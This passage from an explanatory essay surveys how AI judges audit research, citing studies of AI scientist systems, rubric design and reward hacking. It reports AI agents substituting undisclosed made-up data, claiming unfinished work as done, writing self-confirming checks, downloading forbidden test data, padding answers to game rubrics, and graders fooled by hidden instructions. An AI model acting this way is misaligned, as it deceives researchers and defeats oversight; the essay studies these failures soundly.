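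Automated checking went less well in astrophysics. In November 2026 an audit that used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 659 papers in detail reported 872 "major errors". *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's own errors. In one such case, the AI flagged a paper's claim that its simulations of galaxies matched observations. The astrophysicist Paul Torrey, who had co-written a paper criticising that claim, found it perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's proposed correction broke a norm of the field by relying on a single calibration, which astrophysicists generally avoid because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 reported errors, so we can't tell from his comments what share were wrong.

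*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) reports that three weaker, openly available models flagged "clear errors" in most of the articles they checked, and one did so in almost every article. The number of errors flagged depended much more on the model than on the journal.

The best models have improved quickly. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports that in a 2025 benchmark of errors serious enough for a published correction, no model found more than 21.1 per cent of the errors, and at most 6.1 per cent of a model's flags were right. The Russian science journalist Гоменюк (2026) reports in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* that by October 2026 language models had beaten people at finding methodological errors in clinical studies, with Opus 5.5 reaching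 99 per cent. These tests used different material, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. A single percentage also can't measure both how many errors a model catches and how many sound studies it flags.

### Four faults in research run by AI

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied faults that are hard to see in a finished paper. They tested two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which use language models to plan experiments, write and run the code, and write the paper. The researchers invented a puzzle so that the systems could not have seen it in training. A hidden rule accepts or rejects rows of coloured shapes, and the system has to build a program that predicts which rows the rule accepts.

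Luo and colleagues first looked at how the systems chose benchmarks, the standard datasets on which researchers compare methods. A researcher can make a method look good by choosing easy benchmarks. The team offered the systems 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names, listed the best previous score on each, and told them to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 took 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, but 18 per cent when the researchers removed the scores.

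Data leakage happens when information from the test data gets into training. To detect it, the researchers incorrectly labelled a random 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so a system that had not seen the test labels should score no higher than about 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported scores of 97 per cent or more in four of its 20 runs. It had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and the finished papers did not always disclose this.

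To test for metric misuse, the researchers supplied two equally suitable measures of accuracy and planted errors that made one look worse than the other. Reporting only the more flattering measure would have been misuse. They found no sign of this, but the systems' choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, but usually reported both when the colour measure came first.

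Selective reporting was the clearest fault. Each AI research system scores several candidate experiments and continues with the best one. Luo and colleagues gave the scoring step five candidates, then reversed their test scores so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored the test scores, as it should at this stage, would have kept choosing the same candidate. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen the candidate that did worst in training, but after the reversal it did so 49 per cent of the time. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

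### The same judge with and without the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a judge model could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half of them faulty. Where the systems had not produced enough faulty projects, they made some by hand. For data leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

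The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given written rules for the particular fault and returned a yes-or-no verdict with an explanation. In one condition it received only the paper, and in the other it also received the logs and code. In the table, detection is the share of faulty projects that the judge flagged, and false alarms are the share of sound projects it flagged. Accuracy is the share of all 200 verdicts that were right, so guessing would give about 50 per cent.

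| Fault | Material | Accuracy | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | Paper alone | 57.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | With logs and code | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | Paper alone | 45.5% | 47% | 56% |
| | With logs and code | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | Paper alone | 49.0% | 42% | 44% |
| | With logs and code | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | Paper alone | 53.5% | 32% | 25% |
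| | With logs and code | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

With the paper alone, the judge's accuracy was close to chance, and it flagged sound projects for data leakage more often than faulty ones. Adding the logs and code raised accuracy for every fault. For selective reporting, the detection rate more than doubled, while the false alarm rate hardly changed.

(A check like GRIM finds a small slip in this table. With 100 faulty and 100 sound projects, 83 correct flags and 78 correct passes make 161 right answers out of 200, which is 80.5 per cent and not the published 80.0.)

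The researchers made sure the logs reflected the leakage they planted, so the study doesn't show how well a judge would do with incomplete logs. The judge was also a fairly cheap model from early 2025, and newer models should do better with the same material.

### How many flags would be right

Half of the projects in this test were faulty, which is probably not true of papers arriving at a journal. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers report their results selectively. With logs and code, the judge catches 67 per cent of these, or about 34. It also flags 27 per cent of the 950 sound papers, or about 257. Only about one flag in nine is then right:

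34 / (34 + 257) ≈ 12 per cent

With the paper alone, the judge would catch 16 selective papers and wrongly flag about 238 others, so one flag in 16 would be right. With the logs and code as well, it would catch 34, but an editor who spent an hour on each flag would need 291 hours to find them. For half the flags to be right at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 27 per cent to about 3.5 per cent.

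The same judge would do much better where faults are common. In the Into the Unknown benchmark, for example, 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers*.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the judge's instructions. In one of Dong's tests, a judge read programs that each solved one step of a scientific problem. It flagged 68.7 per cent of the correct ones, sometimes on the grounds that they did not solve the whole problem. When Dong reworded the task to name the step, that rate fell to 36 per cent, but the share of faulty programs the judge caught also fell, from 87.7 to 72.8 per cent. A colleague would probably have known from context how much each program was supposed to do.

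### Norms that only look unwritten

Machine-learning researchers all learn not to choose a result by its test score. A reviewer with the full log can list the experiments, see which ones the paper mentions, and check when the test scores came in. The paper leaves out this evidence, so an experienced reviewer who suspects a violation from the paper alone may seem to have an instinct for results that are too good, even though the norm is easy to state.

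Once a judge has a record of Weber's thresholds and the suspensions in the sapphire runs, a rubric can include the norms about them as ordinary criteria.

Released files can also show that a paper's main claim is wrong. One paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference claimed to train only 0.77 per cent of a model's parameters. A reader would have had no reason to doubt that number, but the released model showed that 6.31 per cent had been trained. 程 (2026) reports in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* that an American company found the discrepancy when it used AI agents to audit the conference's 168 oral presentations.

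Newer models do much better with the trace than Luo and colleagues' judge did. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) took 50 claims from a research project run by their own AI system and altered 25 to make the results look better. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 scored an F1 of 0.965 when it had the project's full records. F1 combines the share of false claims that the auditor catches with the share of its flags that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Without the records, the auditor scored 0.268, so it must have missed most of the false claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.667.

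Auditors can miss a violation even when the records contain the evidence. Queen and colleagues gave three auditors the records of a general coding agent, and all three missed that the report had dropped a warning. The agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. The evidence was scattered across the records of separate experiments.

The researchers also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in a paper. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the project's records and an AI auditor to search them. In the group with the auditor, 14 of 33 findings matched a planted error, compared with one of 21 in the other group. The groups were tiny, and the experiment can't separate the benefit of the records from that of the AI. Still, the results suggest that publishing code doesn't help much if the reviewer has only an hour to read it.

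The auditor also found a real violation. In an early run, the AI system had downloaded the test data, though the researchers had told it not to. The auditor identified the round where this happened, so the researchers could restart from an earlier checkpoint.

These auditors mostly check whether a report agrees with its records. Queen and colleagues point out that their scores don't measure whether the science is correct.

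### Repeating the analysis

Rerunning the code is a more demanding check than reading it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published results in social science. Teams without AI reproduced the results 94 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant and 37 per cent for teams that left ChatGPT largely in charge. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than the teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant.

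That experiment used a general chatbot, and agents built for coding have since done far better. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues gave two such agents the data and code from 54 papers. Claude Code got 93.4 per cent of 221 tasks right, and every task right in 78 per cent of the papers. The figures for Codex were 62.1 and 35.8 per cent. Apart from ten tasks that were impossible because material was missing, the researchers included only results they could reproduce themselves, so these rates measure the agents' ability and not the quality of the literature. For comparison, Brodeur and 375 co-authors (2026) reproduced more than 85 per cent of the claims in 110 articles from journals that require authors to share data and code.

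In ten of the tasks the result could not be reproduced, and the right answer was to say so. Both agents always did this when they had only the data and code. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code's success rate fell to 63.3 per cent and Codex's to 90 per cent, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper. An auditor should therefore attempt the calculation before it sees the published result, just as a visitor to a laboratory should work with coded samples.

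Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 48 papers from the data and the description of the methods, without the original code. The agents could recover most of the results, so for this kind of work the written description is often sufficient. Some failures were the agents' own mistakes, and others came from papers that did not fully specify the method.

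*LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) lists details that papers in this field tend to omit, including how the researchers treated missing values, whom they excluded and how they transformed their variables. It calls these "tacit choices", though anyone can read them in the code. Models don't yet compare papers with their code reliably. According to Dong, the best model in Baumgärtner and Gurevych's *SciCoQA* (2026) found 46.7 per cent of the real mismatches between the two. The test did not count details that the paper left out, so it doesn't measure how well a model would find tacit choices.

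Reading the code doesn't always show whether a choice was a good one. A line that removes everyone over 70 from the data may be standard practice in one field and a serious mistake in another. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientist systems, likewise concludes that replication in social science needs expert judgement that no automated test fully captures.

### What leaves no trace

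A record can agree with the paper in every detail and still be wrong. Dong took 74 correct programs and gave each a log, a results file and a report. Dong made the files disagree in 49 of these sets and wrote the same wrong number into all three files in the other 25. A fixed program that traced each number to its source caught all of the 49 but none of the 25. A language model flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case the report gave 1,000 where the calculation gives 1.

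So a model can sometimes catch a false result that leaves no contradiction in the records, if it can calculate the correct one. It could not have done this for the sapphire crystal, because nobody knew the crystal's true *Q* and it had to be measured.

Some violations happen outside the record. A researcher may try ten analyses on a laptop and log only the last. A language model's original training data may have included the test answers before the project's log began, which is why Luo and colleagues invented a new puzzle. They acknowledge that their method may miss faults that the logs don't reflect. A dishonest author could also edit the logs to remove faults, much as Luo and colleagues edited logs to add them. Software can show that somebody changed a file after a certain date, but not that the file was accurate when it was saved.

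Laboratory work is harder to check than work on a computer, because a computer can log every command automatically, while a person at a bench has to decide what to write down. People who consider stirring routine will probably leave the stirring speed out of both their notebooks and their papers. A camera could record some of what they leave out.

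## Why does a longer list of criteria still miss some violations?

Even with complete logs, a judge model needs a definition of what counts as a violation, which usually comes from a rubric. When the judge misses something, adding a criterion often works, but a long list can still omit things that experts care about, and the judge can misapply a criterion that is on it.

### From an expert's judgement to a list

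Suppose Checkhov, the Moscow physicist who visited Glasgow, had written a rubric for sapphire measurements. He might not have thought to include thread length, because short threads were routine for him. He might have recognised a band of grease as too thin but been unable to say how thick it should be. Or he might have written "Change the set-up enough times before accepting a value", which states his norm reasonably well but leaves the judge to interpret "enough".

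People can write down much of what they first leave out if they put in the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes ResearchRubrics, a benchmark whose makers spent more than 2,800 hours on criteria for long research reports. Of these criteria, 39.4 per cent were expectations that users have but never state, which Collins's terms would class as relational tacit knowledge.

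Practitioners can find it harder to put their standards into words than to recognise good work. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising lawyers assessed AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, with answers at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers compared two answers side by side, their judgements closely matched the intended order, with an average correlation of 0.908. When they scored answers against a rubric, the correlation was only 0.150. The lawyers could evidently recognise better work, but their rubric scores reflected little of that ability.

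The difference is probably smaller for real work. *SoK* (2026), a review of legal grading, notes that the better answers in this test were better in every respect, which makes side-by-side comparison easy. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics record that well. Also, nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers.

### Fifteen open problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, tested how fully scientists can state their standards in advance. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and stated the conditions that a successful follow-up would have to meet. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups, so a judge had no correct answer to compare with.

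Claude Opus 5 turned these conditions into a task description and two rubrics for each problem. One rubric covered what the follow-up had to achieve, and the other covered integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper matched the logs. The scientists then went through the drafts line by line and made 112 edits.

Some edits added conditions missing from the drafts. In one plasma physics problem, the agent had to find where a simulation method broke down and repair it. The draft included a check that the repair worked in the case that had failed, and the scientist added a check that the method still worked everywhere it had worked before. Other edits replaced vague words. One draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, and the edit changed this to at least four. Another draft used "degenerate collapse" without defining it.

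Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems. They could read the scientists' conditions and use the internet, and they had no time limit. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, examined each paper four times, along with its code and logs. An item passed only if it passed in at least three of the four runs.

Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed the integrity check. The paper did not match the code in 90 of them, and reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85. In 68, the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done. Only one submission included everything the scientists required, and none met all their conditions for success.

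The pass mark was strict, because a paper that failed one item failed the whole rubric. GPT-6 Astra's submissions passed 97.8 per cent of the integrity items, yet four of its 15 papers failed the integrity check. If 90 per cent of items had been enough, four of its papers would have met the conditions for success.

Adding criteria can catch more violations, but it can also reject more sound papers if a paper must meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly fails 2 per cent of items at random, a faultless paper has only a 36 per cent chance of passing a 50-item rubric.

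GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and one of the nine agents, so it graded its own papers, which ranked first. Bias toward its own papers could have affected the ranking, but it would not explain the main result, since none of those papers met every condition either.

### What the scientists criticised

Lee and colleagues then asked the scientists to read three AI-written follow-ups to their own papers, without telling them which agent wrote each one. None of the three agents was GPT-6 Astra, so this comparison can't show whether the judge favoured its own work. The scientists said whether each follow-up had met its goal, what major weaknesses a reviewer would raise, and whether it came near the quality or impact of the original.

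The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms. Coverage is the share of criticisms that at least one rubric item addressed. Agreement is the share of covered criticisms on which the judge reached the same verdict as the scientist. The last column of the table shows the product of the two.

| Question | Criticisms | Coverage | Agreement where covered | Covered and agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
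| Did the paper meet its stated direction? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Does it approach the original's quality and impact? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

These figures pool all the criticisms, whichever paper they concern. The researchers also calculated a percentage for each paper and averaged those, which gave 89 per cent coverage and 69 per cent agreement on quality and impact. For example, if a rubric covers both criticisms of one paper and five of the ten criticisms of another, the average is 75 per cent, but the pooled figure is seven out of 12, or 58 per cent. The lower pooled coverage means that the rubrics tended to miss a larger share of the criticisms on papers that the scientists criticised more.

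The complete agreement on the first question is a good result for written criteria. The scientists approved the rubrics before seeing any of the AI-written papers, and they reached the same verdicts after reading them. But no submission met every condition, so the test provides little evidence about whether the rubrics would correctly identify a successful submission.

Eighteen of the 73 criticisms about quality and impact had no corresponding rubric item, and the judge disagreed with the scientist on another 20. The sample is small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for pooled coverage is 52 to 100 per cent.

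One scientist complained that the writers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". Lee and colleagues doubt that any rubric item could capture this well. Such writing is also not clearly a violation, since a poorly explained paper can still be sound.

In another case, a scientist objected that a paper on modelling the forces between atoms summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method. The rubric already included two suitable items, on the paper's motivation and its use of the literature. The judge rated the paper well on both, with high confidence, because the paper compared its method with several others. It did make those comparisons, but they did not explain why the method took the form it did.

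### Thinking of criteria and choosing them

Language models can propose hundreds of criteria, so perhaps they could supply the ones experts leave out. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested whether models fail to generate the right criteria or fail to select them from a long list. They used tasks from due diligence, the review of documents before a company makes a large deal.

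GPT-5.6 Sol read the instructions and documents for each task and proposed criteria without seeing the expert's rubric. The researchers had it search in several ways, such as going clause by clause or following one company's name from document to document. On four tasks set aside for testing, it produced between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task, which included an average of 87.6 per cent of the criteria in the expert's rubric.

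The researchers then cut each list to 60 candidates using a simple program, which ranked each candidate by its average similarity to the five others most like it. This favours ideas the model had repeated. The top 60 included only 34.9 per cent of the expert's criteria. As a check, the researchers also picked 60 using the expert's rubric, and those included the full 87.6 per cent.

One task shows the size of the two problems. The expert's rubric for vetting a supplier had 73 criteria. The model failed to generate ten of them, and the program dropped another 40 when it cut the model's criteria to 60, leaving only 23.

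This method ranks a rare but important criterion low because few others in the list resemble it. Asking a language model to prune the list worked even worse. Both selection methods were fairly crude, so a better one might close much of the gap. Generating more candidates in the same way added at most 1.5 percentage points of coverage, while each new way of searching added six to ten points.

These results come from four tasks in one field. The same model proposed the criteria and judged whether they matched the expert's, and no person checked the matches. The model was also scored only against criteria that experts had written down, so failing to find a norm they had left out would not have counted as a miss.

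Keeping every candidate criterion would avoid the selection problem, but the judge would apply hundreds that no expert had chosen. Bad criteria can make a judge less accurate than it would be with none. Chen and colleagues report that a carelessly generated rubric reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent on one benchmark. They add that models tend to write criteria about format and length and neglect unstated constraints, such as whether a task is feasible. On another benchmark, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by about 27 per cent on average.

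### Criteria that appear during grading

Experts may not have a finished list to write down. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave nine people who use language models in industry a tool for building automatic graders. The tool suggested criteria and wrote several possible checks for each. Participants marked a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks.

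The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Even when they graded some outputs first, they kept refining their criteria as they saw more, and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift and concluded that nobody can settle all the criteria until people have judged some outputs.

Nine people is a small sample. The complete agreement on Lee and colleagues' first question also suggests that the conclusion is too strong for narrow goals. Scientists could say in advance what would count as following their direction, but they had more trouble anticipating everything they would dislike about a paper's quality.

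Revising a criterion doesn't always improve it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes domain experts and lay users who revised their criteria after seeing outputs, and raises the question of whether they were discovering what mattered or reacting to those particular outputs. Someone who has read three rambling answers might add "be brief" and then mark down a complex answer that needs to be long. One way to test this would be to have a second expert who hasn't seen the first outputs apply the new criterion to new ones.

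Later tools start from graded work rather than a list of criteria. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which looks for criteria that fit outputs with one score but not outputs with other scores. The resulting rules have to account for every output, including odd ones, and they grow more complex as the outputs grow more varied.

Criteria drift makes a rubric depend on what its writers have already seen. Someone who has reviewed only papers written by humans may not think to check whether all the experiments in a paper took place.

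### Vague words

A listed criterion can still fail because the judge interprets it differently than its writer did. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one interpretation of a word that people could reasonably interpret in several ways, without the discussion people would normally have about it.

Some words have several meanings, and others have fuzzy boundaries. "Harmful" could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a rubric can specify which. "Tall" has one meaning but no exact height at which it starts to apply, so a definition does not remove the borderline cases. In Checkhov's imaginary rubric, "change the set-up" has several possible meanings, and "enough times" has a fuzzy boundary.

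A yes-or-no verdict can hide the fact that a case was close, and it leaves out the arguments against the verdict. In 2023, a school district in Iowa used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue for books prohibited by a new law because they depicted "sex acts". Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that the Bible is a borderline case under such a rule.

The paper acknowledges that people and institutions settle vague terms all the time. Its concern is that a model does this on a much larger scale, and that users tend to treat the model's answer as final and often have no identifiable person to appeal to. The paper is mainly conceptual and does not measure how often this causes harm.

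Gur-Arieh and colleagues are concerned with terms on which reasonable people disagree. Unwritten norms often pose a slightly different problem, because practitioners may agree closely about a phrase that looks vague to everyone else. If a judge decided that six runs on one wire were "enough", it would be making a mistake that any physicist with Checkhov's experience could correct, rather than choosing one of several legitimate readings.

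The physicist would first have to know there was a question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a method from content moderation in which a model applies several rewordings of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the case goes to the policy's writers, who can clarify the text. This is an easy way to find unclear criteria, but it would not catch a model that misreads every wording the same way. The paper on atomic forces shows that asking the model how confident it is would not always help either.

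### Writing for the rubric

Rewarding good scores gives authors and agents a reason to change their work to suit the rubric.

Developers increasingly train language models this way. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, the reward for an answer is

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ

where *s*ₖ is 1 if the judge thinks the answer meets criterion *k* and 0 if not, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose that every criterion describes something a good answer should contain. An extra paragraph might then meet one more criterion, and it costs nothing if it doesn't. Unless a criterion penalises length or irrelevance, the model has every reason to add more.

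*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports this happening in medical consultations. After training, the model wrote four times as much, and in one answer the advice to seek emergency care first appeared two thousand characters in. When two judge models compared pairs of answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs and the other in nearly all of them. But both judges preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing tasks, so this kind of training doesn't always make answers worse.

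A high score might come from a judge that applies the rubric badly or from a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. They trained a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong judge. At intervals, they had three leading models check whether the small model really met the criteria that its judge had newly marked as met.

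With the weak judge, the share of these new passes that all three checkers rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine. Often a criterion required two things and the judge had accepted one as enough. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent, so a better judge prevented most of this problem.

The strong judge did not make up for gaps in the rubric. Even when a model was trained with that judge, AI graders that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while AI graders that did not use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The preferences of AI graders without a rubric don't prove quality, but the loss of accuracy is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

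An agent can also go wrong by checking its work against a list of its own. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 submissions and found that in 58 of them the agent had treated limited checks as proof that it had met broader requirements. In one of these, Claude Fable 5 accidentally left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs against that same schedule, and the program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

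Human authors would face similar temptations. If a rubric for sapphire measurements required three changes to the set-up, a group in a hurry could change the three easiest parts and leave a bad thread in place. Some authors might try to manipulate the judge directly. According to *SoK*, attacks that hid instructions in an answer succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time on average across rubric-based graders.

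### When revision catches up

People can revise a rubric whenever they find a failure. Lee and colleagues suggest turning the scientists' later criticisms into new items. Some training methods revise criteria automatically. *MetaRubric* (2026) rewrites the criteria using the model's errors during training, while *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model can't tailor its answers to one fixed list.

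Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no single rubric can work for every conceivable task. For any fixed, finite list of criteria, there is some possible standard of quality that has no correlation with scores on the list. But the proof allows the standard to be anything, including one invented to defeat the list, so it doesn't show that a list can't capture physicists' actual standards for a sapphire measurement. It also doesn't apply to a list that people keep changing.

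Revising the list works well when someone notices a failure and can say what was wrong, and when similar failures recur. The problem with stirring speed in the breast-cancer experiments meets these conditions, since adding a line about it to a checklist would protect later laboratories.

How long it takes to revise a list of criteria depends heavily on how often reviewers notice the faults it misses. Suppose that 1 per cent of papers contain a certain fault. If experts always recognise it, the chance that they read 300 papers without finding an example is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If they recognise it only one time in ten, the chance is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent. If the papers leave out the evidence of the fault, as a report of one morning's sapphire runs would, reading more of them does not help.

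Revision of the rubric can also fall behind when the people or models under review adapt to it. A model in training can produce thousands of answers between two meetings of an expert panel, so it may find a new weakness in the rubric before the panel has fixed the last one. Automatic revision is much faster, but it can correct only the failures that the revising model detects.

Adding items helps least when the rubric already has the right items but the judge misapplies them, as happened with the criticism of the paper on atomic forces. An editor could raise coverage by adding "Does the paper walk the reader through its findings?", even if the judge then passed every paper. Anyone who revises a rubric should therefore measure agreement as well as coverage, using new papers and experts who write their criticisms before seeing the new list.

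## Can a model learn a norm that nobody has stated?

An apprentice can learn a norm by seeing which pieces of work the master accepts and which the master sends back. A model can learn in a similar way from thousands of pieces of work labeled with experts' verdicts. Training adjusts the model until its verdicts match the experts'. Nobody has to write down the criteria, so none can be left out because someone forgot it.

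But a model that matches the experts on past cases may have learned something other than the norm. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, retells the story of an image classifier that recognised horses very well by relying on a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in the collection. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test did not expose the problem. Similarly, if every accepted run in the Glasgow sapphire records used silk thread, a judge trained on those records might learn to require silk, and then reject the Australian group that got a high value with tungsten wire.

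### Following a rule or only fitting it

Budding argues that language models can hold tacit knowledge in the sense the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies's definition depends on how a system stores a rule, not on whether people have written it down, so even a rule in every textbook can count. This makes the term much broader than it is in Collins's work.

A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule and looks it up. It merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to fit. For example, a program that correctly sorts cats from dogs fits the rule "pointy ears mean cat", but may fit "slit pupils mean cat" equally well. Tacit knowledge, as Davies defines it, lies between the two. The system doesn't store the rule as a statement, but a single internal mechanism produces all the answers that fall under it.

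Budding finds preliminary evidence for such mechanisms in a 2022 experiment by Meng and colleagues, who altered a small part of a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave the new answer to differently worded questions about the tower, while most of its unrelated answers stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately, changing one would not have changed the others.

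Davies thought that neural networks could not qualify, because they represent the same word differently in different contexts. Budding replies that modern models represent similar meanings similarly enough for the same mechanism to process them. This reply relaxes one of Davies's conditions. Budding also notes that some edits failed to carry over or changed unrelated answers, and that another team could edit facts at other places in the network about equally well. The experiment used an early model and concerned the location of a landmark, which is far simpler than how many changes to a set-up are enough.

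The distinction is still useful for testing a judge, even without looking inside it. An overseer can change one thing at a time in a piece of work. If the judge has learned the sapphire norm, its verdict should change when the log shows one suspension instead of ten, but not when the log names a different laboratory.

### What peer reviewers reward

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science*, tried to infer norms from the scores reviewers gave to papers. They collected 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, mostly in computer science, and paired papers with much higher-scoring ones. Their main experiments used 5,000 pairs.

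The researchers first asked a model, without showing it any papers, what makes one paper appear stronger than another. It mostly listed familiar virtues such as theoretical rigour. They then showed it summaries of 50 pairs of papers and asked for five explanations of why the higher-scoring papers had done better. A model checked each explanation against all the pairs, and the researchers repeated the process with the pairs that no explanation fitted. After four rounds they had 20 explanations, which together covered 97 per cent of the pairs.

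The later explanations were more about presentation, specifically whether a paper told a good story and connected its work to other research, including in other fields. The table shows the five explanations that gained most once the model saw real pairs and the five that lost most.

| | Share of the model's answers before it saw papers | Share of its explanations of real scores | Share of mentions in reviewers' comments |
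|---|---|---|---|
| Five that gained most, such as storytelling | 15% | 61% | 21% |
| Five that lost most, such as rigour | 68% | 17% | 50% |

Reviewers' comments were closer to what the model listed before it saw any papers than to the qualities that explained the most pairs. Across the explanations, how often reviewers mentioned a quality had a correlation of 0.49 with the model's initial list and −0.14 with how many pairs the quality explained. The second correlation is too weak to distinguish from zero with only 20 explanations. What reviewers praised and criticised in their comments accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in their scores.

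Bao and colleagues conclude that reviewers reward storytelling without admitting it. The pattern held with models from three other companies, and the explanations also covered more than 95 per cent of 5,000 new pairs. Chance alone could produce such high coverage. If each of 20 explanations had an independent one-in-six chance of fitting a given pair, 97 per cent of pairs would fit at least one.

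The study also relied on a model to decide which paper was more rigorous, and the model was less confident about rigour than about storytelling. A summary shows how a paper is presented, but it may not show whether a proof holds or an experiment had proper controls. Storytelling could therefore seem to matter more to reviewers only because the model was better at judging it. Verdicts from full papers mostly agreed with verdicts from summaries, but the model could be poor at judging rigour in both. To find out what reviewers reward, someone would have to rewrite a paper's story without changing the science and see whether the score changed.

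Even if reviewers reward a good story, this may not be a norm. They might reject the habit if they saw these figures. Scores reflect everything that influenced the reviewers, including things they would not defend as standards of good work.

### What expert tutors do but did not say

A model can also turn experts' behaviour into written advice. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested this on mathematics tutoring conversations with children in the first five years of American schooling. Each conversation ended with a child's mistake and was paired with a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply. Earlier researchers had interviewed four experts about how they respond to mistakes and condensed the answers into a three-step guide.

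Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, 320 of these conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. To test the resulting advice, they had GPT-4o reply to 122 new mistakes with and without it. They also had 456 people with no experience of tutoring mathematics each reply to five mistakes after reading one version of the advice or none. A model scored every reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring it was, and also scored GPT-4o's replies for sounding human.

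| Advice | GPT-4o's gain over no advice | How far novices scored below experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.84 |
| Guide from expert interviews | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's advice without seeing conversations | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's advice from 320 conversations | 0.72 | −0.09 |

The advice extracted from conversations did best in both tests. Among the novices, it scored about half a point higher than the experts' own guide, mostly because the replies were more caring. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. GPT-4o's second step was to acknowledge the child's effort, and its last was to end with encouragement. The experts' guide mentioned encouragement only as one of ten possible strategies.

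In Collins's terms, this looks like mismatched salience. The experts could describe encouragement but did not see how much a novice needed to hear about it. GPT-4o could compare expert and novice replies, so it could pick out something that experts did and novices often left out. Its advice gave unstable results when based on one to three conversations, but did consistently well with many more.

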